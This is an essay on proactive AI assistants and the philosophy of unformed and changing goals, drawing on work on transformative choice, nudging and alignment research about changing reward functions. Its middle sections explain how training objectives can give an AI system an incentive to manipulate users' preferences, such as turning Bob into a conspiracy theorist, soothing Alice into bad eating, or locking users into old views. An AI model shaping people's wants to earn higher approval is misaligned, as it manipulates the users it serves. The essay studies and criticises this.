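# Helping people with goals they have not yet formed, without steering what they come to want

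## Unspoken, unformed and future goals

A proactive assistant is an AI system that makes suggestions or takes actions before its user asks for them, so it has to guess what the user wants or will want. Often the guess concerns something small, such as a meeting that needs moving, and the user can immediately say whether it was right. It is harder to guess a person's goals, the lasting preferences around which she organises her plans. People keep some of their goals to themselves and have yet to work out others, and a well-timed suggestion can change what they end up wanting. Philosophers have studied this last possibility mainly by looking at people deciding whether to do something that will change them and at governments that steer their citizens' choices.

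Suppose a trainee lawyer has an assistant that can see her browsing, email and calendar. For two months she has kept going back to articles about nursing but has said nothing about it. The assistant could do nothing, ask whether she is thinking of becoming a nurse, show her some nursing courses, or book her a place at a nursing school's open day and put the date in her calendar.

Products that can do most of this went on sale in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI announced its version, called Dots, on September 29. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes agents that keep running after the user closes the chat, each with its own cloud computer and browser and access to more than 4,000 apps. A Dot monitors ongoing work, suggests the next step or completes it, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Its tasks include research, drafting documents and writing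 software, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026). On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can now sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords. Anthropic has shown a rival, Claude Duet, which was not yet widely available in October (Schoon, 2026, *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent*). Meta's assistant, Muse, was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch.

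That last detail comes from *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler also thinks that most people have no idea what to do with these tools. If he is right, many users are leaving the assistant to choose the task and to guess much of what they want. The approval step gives them limited protection, because it can stop a purchase, but a suggestion has already had its effect by the time the user turns it down.

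### Three kinds of goal

What the assistant should do depends partly on the goal, if any, behind the trainee's reading. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) discusses nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options in place. He distinguishes ends that a person already has, ends that she has not set but would set in a particular way if she had the chance, and ends that are unset and undetermined. The cases that matter here can be called unspoken, unset and open goals.

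Suppose the trainee decided in March to leave the law and has told nobody. Her goal is unspoken, but it already exists, so anticipating it means detecting it. A guess about it is either right or wrong, and she could confirm or correct it if she chose to. Booking the open day might be presumptuous, and it might reveal her decision if her employer can see her calendar, but it would not give her a goal she lacked.

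Now suppose she has never asked herself the question, but would conclude that she'd rather be a nurse if she had a free weekend to think. Her goal is unset, and anticipating it means predicting the result of thinking she hasn't done. She can't check the prediction by introspection because she has no answer yet, and asking her may start her thinking. Pettigrew expects the evidence in such cases to be statistical, showing that nearly everyone with certain features who has considered the question reaches the same conclusion. He doesn't think this insults anyone's freedom. We predict that a stranger will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain, and our prediction doesn't make the stranger less free. But nearly everyone would make that choice, and trainee lawyers who read about nursing are unlikely to be so uniform. If six in ten of them would choose nursing on reflection, the assistant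 still doesn't know whether this one would.

In the remaining case her goal is open. A good week on a hospital ward would tip her toward nursing, and an interesting trial would tip her back, so there is no hidden answer to guess. The assistant may still predict her behaviour very well, because its own suggestions help cause it. If it shows courses to a thousand people like her and 700 enrol, a forecast that 70 percent of the next thousand will enrol may well be accurate, provided they are shown the courses too. That accuracy is not evidence of what any of them wanted beforehand.

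Having an open goal is different from being indifferent. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, a 2023 introduction to the subject, set out the usual requirement that preferences be complete, meaning that for any options A and B, a person prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them. An indifferent person has compared the two and wants them equally. If a person's preferences are incomplete, there are options for which none of the three is true. If the trainee ranked law and nursing equally, an extra £500 a year for law should make her choose law, and if she still can't choose, she had not ranked them equally. Unset and open goals are both gaps of this sort, and they differ in whether anything about her already determines how the gap would be filled. Strohmaier and Messerli count filling a gap as a change of preference, so an assistant that helps someone fill one has changed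 her preferences, even if it has overturned none of them.

These cases look much the same to the assistant. The trainee's forty articles about nursing are consistent with a secret decision, a question she has never faced or a question with no answer yet. She may also have no interest in nursing and be working on a clinical negligence claim. Acting first and watching her response is a poor way to find out. Pettigrew points to experiments by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji in which people with no strong prior preference tended to choose whichever option they met first. If the trainee picks the course at the top of the assistant's list, her choice may show only that she had no firm view before she saw the list.

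### Choices that change the chooser

The standard account of rational choice is expected-utility theory. For each option, the chooser lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how much she values it (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

She then takes the option with the highest total. OUPblog illustrates this with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. To use invented numbers, suppose carrying one is worth 4 if it rains and 5 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. At a 30 percent chance of rain, the totals are 4.7 for carrying it and 5.6 for leaving it, so the walker leaves it at home. At 50 percent they are 4.5 and 4, so he takes it. The method works because he knows what it is like to get wet, and because getting wet won't change how much he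 minds it. Some choices lack one or both of these features.

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, introduced the term now used for such choices, "transformative". In her account, an experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. A transformative experience is both. Paul's (2019) *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* opens with an offer from Dracula to become a vampire, then turns to having a child, joining the military, emigrating and becoming a lawyer, a change the trainee may already be going through.

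In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) bases the argument about knowledge on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour inside a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she does not know what it is like to see red, so she doesn't know which feelings and desires the sight will produce in her. Even if someone assured her that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at seeing red is like. She therefore cannot say how much the experience will be worth to her, which means she cannot fill in U(o) in the formula. Paul holds that a person without children is in Mary's position, and that it is not rational to choose for or against having a child on the basis of what one imagines it would be like. This applies only to choices made on that basis, so a trainee who compares nursing with law on pay and job security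 can fill in the formula as usual. But if she wants to know whether she would find the life of a nurse fulfilling, she cannot, on Paul's view, work that out in advance.

Several philosophers think this overstates our ignorance. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul in the same journal volume, argues that new experiences resemble old ones, and that the partial knowledge this gives us is often enough to estimate how desirable an experience would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports a similar objection from Elizabeth Harman, that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that a person who knew enough beforehand had already had the transformative part of the experience. This preserves her definition, but it means that fewer choices are transformative and that which ones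 are differs from person to person. If the trainee nursed her father through his last illness, becoming a nurse may not be transformative for her, and her browsing history may show no sign of this.

An assistant might try to predict how someone will value a new experience from other people's reports, such as satisfaction scores from ten thousand lawyers who retrained. The encyclopedia describes an argument by Moss that such figures provide less knowledge than they seem to. Suppose half of those who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one does not know that her own chance is 50 percent. Similarly, an average for career-changers applies to the trainee only if she can rule out belonging to a group that fares differently, and when the experience is new to her, she may not know which of her traits matter. The argument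 seems right, but it supports getting better data and being more cautious, and does not rule out estimates that are good enough to act on.

The personal side of transformation is harder to deal with, because the choice may change her utilities even if she knows exactly what nursing is like. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* describes research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi, which suggests that people who emigrate come to share more of the values of their new country. Someone who knows this before emigrating still has to decide whether to use the values she holds now or those she will hold later.

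Some thirty years before Paul's book, Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Opting* (Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin yearbook, 1984/85) that decision theory suits middle-sized decisions but fails for big ones. She calls a big decision a case of opting when it is likely to transform the person's beliefs and desires and is irrevocable, at least in practice. The person must also know both of these things as she decides, and the option she rejects must stay with her afterwards as a measure of how her life has gone. Since what is rational for a person depends on her beliefs and desires, someone who opts exchanges one "rationality base" for another. Ullmann-Margalit compares the change to a gestalt switch. When the opter decides, she has only her present beliefs and desires to reason from, and her whole way of assigning value may shift, so she cannot calculate her new values from her old ones.

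Ullmann-Margalit does not conclude that people who opt are irrational. Where they can, she thinks, they sensibly break the big decision into small reversible steps, such as living together before marrying, or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a chair there. An open day at a nursing school looks like a step of this kind. But Ullmann-Margalit also describes drifting, in which a person knowingly makes one small decision after another and sees only in hindsight that they add up to a big one. If an assistant shows the trainee some courses, then books the open day, then drafts an application, it could be helping her test a new life or helping her drift into one, depending on whether she knows what the steps are for.

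### When help changes the want

Satisfaction is normally good evidence that help was good. The person wanted something before the helper came along, the helper provided it, and she can compare what she got with what she wanted. The comparison means less once the help has altered the want. Pettigrew shows this with a case he calls Happy Parent, about someone who mildly prefers to remain child-free but would come to love an adopted child. He gives the two lives these illustrative values:

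| Point of view | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

Suppose someone would be grateful if the government nudged them into adopting a child, but would be content to be child-free if left alone. Because they would approve of either outcome, their approval cannot by itself show that the nudge was legitimate. Pettigrew's first reaction is that it was not.

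In a note in *Big Decisions* (2006), the later version of her essay, Ullmann-Margalit tells a similar story she had heard about a real man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. On whether he chose rightly, she writes, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" In another note, she extends the idea to institutions, which could use incentives to steer people's big decisions, for example by making lawyers more likely to go into legal services than corporate practice.

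An assistant can do on a small scale what those institutions would do. Suppose it books the open day, and five years later the trainee is a contented nurse who thanks it. If it had instead sent her an article about careers at the criminal bar, she might have become a contented barrister and been just as thankful. Her thanks therefore don't show whether the booking was good for her. Friends and teachers change what people want all the time, often for the better, but successful manipulation, influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person, could earn the same thanks. This is least of a problem if her goal was unspoken, because she already wanted to be a nurse. If her goal was unset, there is at least a fact about what she would have concluded alone to check the result against, but there is no such fact if her goal was open.

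Holding back does not remove the difficulty. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes two ways in which assistants that predict wants could go wrong. A system tuned to make its user predictable might keep catering to her existing preferences until she finds it hard to notice that she wants something else. The trainee's assistant would be doing this if it filled her screen with legal news because she is a lawyer. A system tuned for engagement might instead exploit the fact that its user's preferences are fluid.

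There are five main positions on what the assistant should do instead:

- It should serve only the goals she has now, and leave nursing alone until she brings it up.
- It may act on a guess about her future, provided that the person she becomes will approve.
- It should do what she would choose for herself if she were well informed and had thought it through.
- It should leave the goal for her to settle and help her do the settling, which may include what Agnes Callard calls aspiration, or working toward a value one does not yet fully grasp.
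- It should sometimes push against what she wants, when her wants are adaptive preferences that she formed by adjusting to poor options.

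## Serving only the goals a person has now

An assistant that serves only the trainee's present goals would not bring up nursing until she did. This may seem unhelpful after forty articles. The case for it is that if developers train an assistant to do more, and reward it for how satisfied its users are later, it can earn that reward in two ways. It can find out what people want and provide it, or it can change people so that they want something easier to provide. Changing them may well take less effort.

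*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. Although her contentment is real, the Alice who gave the instruction might be horrified. This happens without anyone designing the assistant to manipulate her.

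### Modelling wants that change

Engineers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function represents what the person wants and stays fixed throughout.

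Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each cognitive state θ has a reward function R_θ, which scores every step as the person would in that state. T gives the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that action a will move the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. A change in θ isn't always a change of goal, since cognitive states also include beliefs and moods. These are included because existing methods of learning what people want from their feedback can't cleanly separate them from preferences.

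Each version of the person can score the same step differently. If one policy is best by every version's scores, the choice is clear. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide whose scores count.

They also need a definition of influence, since people change their minds without any help from AI. They use an inaction baseline, which is how the person's reward function would have developed had the system done nothing. Formally, they assume a policy π_noop that always takes a "no operation" action. Under that policy the person might go through various sequences of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, each with some probability. Another policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

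P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. Influence is measured against a baseline, which for the trainee is what she would have come to think about nursing with the assistant switched off. The definition includes side effects that the system isn't aiming at, and it doesn't treat influence as bad, since an effective maths tutor would count. It also requires some action that amounts to doing nothing, which may or may not be a neutral standard.

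### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his old self. At first, Bob scores the system doing nothing at 10 and showing him the theories at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and showing him the theories at 100.

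Suppose developers have the system maximise real-time reward, which means that Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at that step. Recommender systems that learn from clicks do roughly this. The first time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist, so he scores it −100. By the second showing he has become one, and he scores that showing and every later one 100. Over H steps, influencing him at every step gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for doing nothing.

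| Steps counted | Total from constant influence | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

A system that counts three or more steps will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because influencing him gives a higher total score from the third step on. Bob originally wanted never to see conspiracy content, even if he later came to like it. If the system used his original scores throughout, each showing would lower its total by 100, so it would leave him alone. This is the strongest argument for serving only the goals people have now.

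A sceptic may feel that the numbers are rigged, since Bob should score becoming a conspiracy theorist far below −100 if he dreads it. Carroll and colleagues reply that he could raise the penalty until influencing him no longer raised the total score, but the later Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Adding the two Bobs' scores together also assumes that they use the same scale.

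That assumption can lead to strange results. In another of the paper's examples, a person in one state of mind rates inaction 5 and an intervention 0. The intervention puts them in another state of mind, in which they rate inaction 25 and the intervention 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while intervening nine times and stopping at the last step totals 185. The system intervenes, though neither version wants it to, because it scores more when the person gives higher ratings.

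Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases with two reward functions, finitely many states, no randomness and a change that the person can't reverse. Suppose the best long-run average score per step that the system could earn after influence is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best it could earn without influence. Then, once the system looks far enough ahead, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward influences the person. The system loses points once, when it changes the person, but gains them at every later step. If the change loses 500 points and then earns an extra point a day, the system makes up the loss after 500 days. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is much the same. The theorem also doesn't establish how far ahead is far enough, and a real system might never discover the strategy.

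### Looking less far ahead, or further

Since influencing Bob yields a net gain only from the third step, developers might limit the system to planning one or two steps ahead, in which case it would not influence him. A short horizon also rules out any other influence that takes longer to carry out than the system can plan for.

But some influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait gets a higher score than ordinary news at the first click, then leaves the reader disillusioned with whatever the system recommends afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead therefore picks the clickbait. Looking further ahead counts the reader's lower later scores against it, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon brings back the problem of Bob and may create new ones. A system that plans over months could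 stop recommending clickbait and learn to make its users addicted.

There may not even be a single threshold. In one case that Carroll and colleagues construct, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Influence is the better policy only if the system counts between 6 and 15 steps. In another case, influence is optimal for every odd number of steps and for no even number. That case is unlikely to arise in practice, but it means no general rule about horizons can be right.

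Developers can also be wrong about how far ahead their system optimizes. Suppose a video site always recommends the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Although the site picks only one video at a time, its predictions account for later recommendations, because those affect the length of the session. Each round of retraining updates the predictions to fit the latest recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining arrives at the same policy as planning the whole session in advance.

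### The cost of holding people to their goals

Changing the horizon doesn't reliably remove the incentive, so it becomes more attractive to count only the scores the person would have given at the outset. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "initial reward". It protects Bob only if the system learns what he wants before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it learns this afterwards, its best policy is to keep him one. If he drifts back to his old views by chance, it will show him conspiracy theories until he believes them again, whatever he now says.

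This is lock-in, which means holding a person to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the more ordinary case of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. It may keep encouraging these patterns even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

"The goals she has now" can mean the goals a person had when the assistant learned them, or the goals she has at each moment. An assistant serving the first would refuse to order Alice fast food, and one serving the second would order it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which is about assistants that build up an understanding of their user over many conversations, proposes the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases in which the assistant lets that understanding override the user's current instruction without her authorisation.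 Alice authorised her assistant in advance to refuse to order fast food, but the trainee has not authorised an assistant to ignore her request for nursing courses on the grounds that she has always been a lawyer.

Serving a person's initial goals can also push her away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man they call Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that judges each step by the scores he would originally have given it will talk him into poetry and then keep encouraging him, although as a poet he scores every further step at −10. The assistant would act the same way if he scored each step at −1,000, because the scores he gives as a poet don't count.

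Derek chose poetry knowing what he would have to give up, which seems a fair reason for the assistant to encourage him at the start. But it is a poor reason to keep him at it five years later, when he no longer has the ambition and wants to stop.

Bob's case suggests that an AI should respect what a person wants at the start, but Carroll and colleagues describe another case with the same numbers that may suggest the opposite. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has some energy, she scores it at 100 and would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana. If they are right, no rule based only on the scores and how actions change them can give the correct answer in both cases, because any such rule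 must treat the two cases alike.

### Eight objectives and where they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might choose once they accept that people change. Each objective either allows influence that seems wrong or forbids too much.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. |
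| Final reward | The person as they are at the end, for every step | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even with a horizon of one step, because he approves afterwards. |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start, for every step | It locks Bob in if he already believes the theories, and it makes Derek an unhappy poet. |
| Natural shifts reward | The versions of the person that would have existed under inaction, weighted by their probability | It can't help people improve on how they would have developed anyway, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. |
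| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at each step, but only for policies that leave their development as it would have been | It rules out good influence along with bad, and often leaves little besides inaction. |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, for the next step only | It picks clickbait, and it can't make plans that a user would welcome. |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the developers consider correct | Someone has to choose that version, and serving it can still push the person away from it, as with Derek. |
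| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about, each with a veto | It often permits only inaction. |

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is the most cautious of them. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person expects to do at least as well from it as from inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the total score that the person in cognitive state θ would expect to give the policy π. The system then needs a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every version of the person and better for at least one. This doesn't require comparing one version's scores with another's, and no version ends up worse off, in its own judgment, than if the system had never existed.

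The drawback is that any version of a person can veto anything. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, tired Diana vetoes the nudge, and Derek the poet vetoes the encouragement to write, so the system must do nothing in all three cases.

The system can help Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor as a cook would prefer cooking and Taylor as a teacher would prefer teaching, but every version agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But it has no basis for choosing between them, which is what Taylor needs help with. The trainee lawyer may not get even this much help. If some version of her would rather remain a lawyer than have the assistant steer her toward nursing, that version can block the help, however unlikely she is to exist and however little she would lose. The problem may get worse as assistants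 improve, because every version the system could bring about has a veto, and a more persuasive assistant could bring about more of them.

Inaction always passes ParetoUD's first test, but it fails the second if, as in Taylor's case, another policy is better for everyone. Kanwal and Tran (2026) therefore aren't quite right when they argue in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD is trivial because inaction always satisfies it. Their prediction that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations is more convincing, and Carroll and colleagues say much the same.

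Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, so developers should limit how AI may change people instead of aiming for neutrality. They would limit how much conflict a system may create between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values, and how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events when she looks back at the end. Bob would be within the second limit, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist and happy to be one. That limit could only work alongside the others they have in mind, which include protection against manipulation.

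### When holding back does harm

Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that leaving people as they are can harm them, which would mean that inaction is not always a safe fallback. Her example is a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from taking up pursuits that might change what they value. Most of us would call it authoritarian, even if its members were content with their values. It would be exercising arbitrary power over them and taking away their freedom to shape their own lives. If we had to design a society without knowing our place in it, we would want to protect that freedom for everyone. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's point that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, which gives them a reason to leave themselves room to change their minds. Her argument applies only to legitimate changes, so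 it also requires a test of legitimacy.

The obstruction can happen without anyone intending it. Ammann adapts an idea that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. What we value directs our attention. Once we express a value as a measure, such as a grade average for education, our attention narrows to what the measure captures. Students and teachers then stop noticing things like curiosity or wisdom, so they miss the experiences that might have led them to revise the measure.

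AI could make this worse by applying the measures more thoroughly. A person reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm's criteria leave something out. If a system ranks the applications by the existing criteria, people at the firm may never see that candidate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but raises a similar worry, that a personal assistant that satisfies current preferences too perfectly may remove the friction that prompts people to refine them.

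A defender of present goals can answer that the trainee can still become a nurse even if the assistant doesn't suggest it. That is a good answer while she has plenty of other sources of ideas. It gets weaker as the assistant handles more of what she reads and whom she meets, because leaving nursing out then comes close to hiding it.

Another reply is that a person's deepest values should stay fixed and only her views about how to pursue them should change. Perhaps the trainee has always wanted to look after people and has now found a better way to do it. But if the assistant has recorded her goal as becoming a partner in her law firm, it will protect that plan instead of the value behind it.

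### Relearning what people want

If the assistant keeps asking the trainee about her goals and updates its picture of her every week, it can serve her present goals without tying her to last year's. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) develops this idea for whole societies. Freedman imagines that the Dartmouth summer project of 1956 had succeeded in creating AI, and that we were still using a system with the values of that time. Repeating the whole training process whenever values shift would be expensive, and developers might put it off or skip it, so the proposal is meant to make updating cheap.

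Developers learn a small number of basic scoring functions from a large set of people's choices between pairs of answers, and they describe each person by the weight she gives to each function. To answer a question, the AI proposes several answers, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developers ask new people a short list of questions, estimate their weights without changing the basic functions, and add their models to the pool of jurors.

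Freedman tried this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The personal models put pairs of answers in the right order 86 to 91 percent of the time. The juries from the three centuries chose different answers on most questions. The test favoured the method, because Freedman specified the simulated people's values by hand, using the same six moral dimensions that served as the basic functions. Real changes in moral views may not fit dimensions that developers chose beforehand.

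Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury's values can be from the population's. The distance is at most the sum of three errors, which come from misjudging individual jurors, from having a limited number of them, and from using jurors whom the developers recruited in earlier rounds. The last of these is staleness:

staleness ≤ (ω − 1) × δ / 2

Here ω is the number of recruitment rounds the jury draws on, and δ is the most the population's values can move between rounds. With jurors from the last five rounds, staleness is at most 2δ. Drawing on fewer rounds reduces staleness but makes the jury smaller.

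This limit concerns how closely the AI follows people's values, whatever caused those values to change. If the AI itself were turning a population into conspiracy theorists, each new round of jurors would include more of them, and the system could follow the change with very little error. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about one person. Once a system has locked Bob in, asking him again doesn't help, because he will say he wants to stay as he is.

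Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build on that work with a model in which the assistant's picture of the user also affects the user. Her values move toward whatever suits her circumstances at a rate w, and toward the assistant's picture of her at a rate α. The assistant moves its picture toward her actual values at a rate λ. If her circumstances change at a steady speed v, her values end up behind them by a constant distance, which one can write as

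lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

At the paper's default settings, w is 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1, so the user is 40 steps behind her circumstances. Without the assistant's pull she would be 20 steps behind. Raising λ to 0.5, so that the assistant relearns five times as fast, cuts the lag to 24 steps, but some extra lag remains as long as the assistant has any pull. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updating could make the system oscillate.

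The user may not notice that she is falling behind. In the model, she decides how much to rely on the assistant by how well its picture of her values matches them, and that match doesn't depend on how strongly the assistant influences her. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because she keeps using an assistant that agrees with her while both of them lose touch with her circumstances.

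These results assume that the assistant influences its user and that some set of values suits her circumstances best. The remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose also relies on the second assumption, because the assistant would reduce its influence when the user's values are far from the ones that suit her circumstances. To do that, it would have to know which values those are. It would then be relying on a judgment about how she ought to change, which an assistant serving only her present goals was supposed to avoid.

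Relearning quickly also means reacting to changes that aren't real. The trainee may have read about nursing only because she had two bad months at work. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on aligning AI to human feedback that is unstable over time, points to longitudinal data as a way to learn whether and how people's preferences change. An assistant collects such data on its user, but its suggestions have influenced the behavior it records.

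Current systems still have trouble keeping up with changes in users' interests. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses engagement records from real platforms to analyse 1,554 cases of a user's lasting interest in a category of content. In 77 percent of cases the user kept coming back to the category, and in 13 percent the interest faded. On a test of how well AI systems handle such changes, the best performer, GPT-5.5 with a text-based memory, scored 79.9 percent, with an "outdated rate" of 25.7 percent. *PersonaMem-v3* treats recurring interests as the easy cases, which an assistant can usually regard as long-term preferences. But Bob would keep returning to conspiracy theories for as long as the system supplied them, and his clicks alone would not show whether his taste was settled or the system was sustaining it.

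## Letting the later self judge

Parents who make a child practise the piano sometimes say that the child will be glad of it one day. An assistant could apply the same standard. If the trainee lawyer would become a nurse and be glad that the assistant booked the open day, the booking is legitimate on this view. The standard doesn't tie her to plans she would have outgrown, and she, rather than the assistant's developers, judges the booking.

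The best-known version comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book *Nudge* defends governments that steer people's choices without removing any options. They hold that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew paraphrases the test, a nudge passes if the person would assent to it afterwards, under ideal conditions. She would have all the relevant evidence and as much time to reflect as she wanted, and she would reason without bias, temptation or limits on her ability to calculate. Nobody is ever in that position, so whoever plans the nudge has to predict whether she would assent.

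The test works well in a library cafeteria that lists its healthy dishes first. Many customers want a long and healthy life but pick something unhealthy at the counter. The order of the menu makes them more likely to choose a dish that suits a goal they already had. They still have that goal after lunch, so their approval is good evidence that the nudge helped them.

Pettigrew adds that we should ask whether people are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the choice. Someone who would rather make her own mistakes may enjoy the salad and still resent the way the menu steered her to it. A user who wants her assistant to stay out of her career could likewise be happy as a nurse and still disapprove of the booking, in which case the booking would fail the test.

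The ideal conditions also depend on judgments that people dispute. Suppose a man pays £140 a month into his pension, and a nudge would get him to pay £200. The extra £60 would bring him more happiness in retirement than it does now, but he cares far less about his retired self than about his present one. If caring so little is irrational, the ideal conditions exclude that attitude, and he will probably approve of the nudge. If it is rational, he keeps the attitude and may well object. Pettigrew thinks the government should nearly always go by the man's own idea of what is rational, unless he holds it because of misleading evidence.

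### Approval that the nudge creates

A nudge can pass this test by changing what the person values. In Happy Parent, the government nudges someone who mildly prefers to stay child-free into adopting, and the nudge passes because she comes to love the child. Pettigrew objects that the government steered her toward an end she did not have, knowing that her ends would change as a result. In a harsher version, from *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021), she is firmly opposed to adoption and the government wears her down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. When she learns what it did, she is still happy about it, because raising the child has become the most important thing in her life. Telling her everything doesn't help, because she judges it by the values she acquired through the blackmail. Training an AI to maximise a person's final approval has the same fault, which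 is why Bob became a conspiracy theorist under that objective.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that approval like hers need not be confused. Harman describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should, and this looks like good reasoning. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way, because she would love the child and be glad to have had it, but she ought to wait. Some failures of this reasoning are easy to explain, as when a drug makes people pleased with terrible choices. That explanation doesn't fit the young mother, who can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably not wish her child away.

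Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if a person reasonably expects that she will later have a preference, that it will be reasonable, and that she will be no worse placed to judge, she should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are supposed to be true and the truth stays the same, so we can treat a well-informed later self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love and what has shaped us, and these change. At fourteen the girl has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have the reason that will justify her later preference.

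Harman finds the same pattern in Parfit's surgery example. On Thursday, a patient would rather have a painful operation on Sunday than a worse one on Saturday. When he wakes on Sunday with no memory of the day before, he hopes he has already had the worse one, because then it would be over. He has learned nothing new about which operation hurts more, yet each preference seems reasonable when he has it.

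In Harman's view, gladness is still evidence that a choice was good, because that is usually why people are glad of it, as with the paper. It is poor evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from love for someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. So if a user is glad that her assistant moved a meeting, moving it was probably right. But if the trainee becomes a nurse who is devoted to her patients and can't imagine herself as a barrister, her gladness is much weaker evidence that the assistant should have booked the open day.

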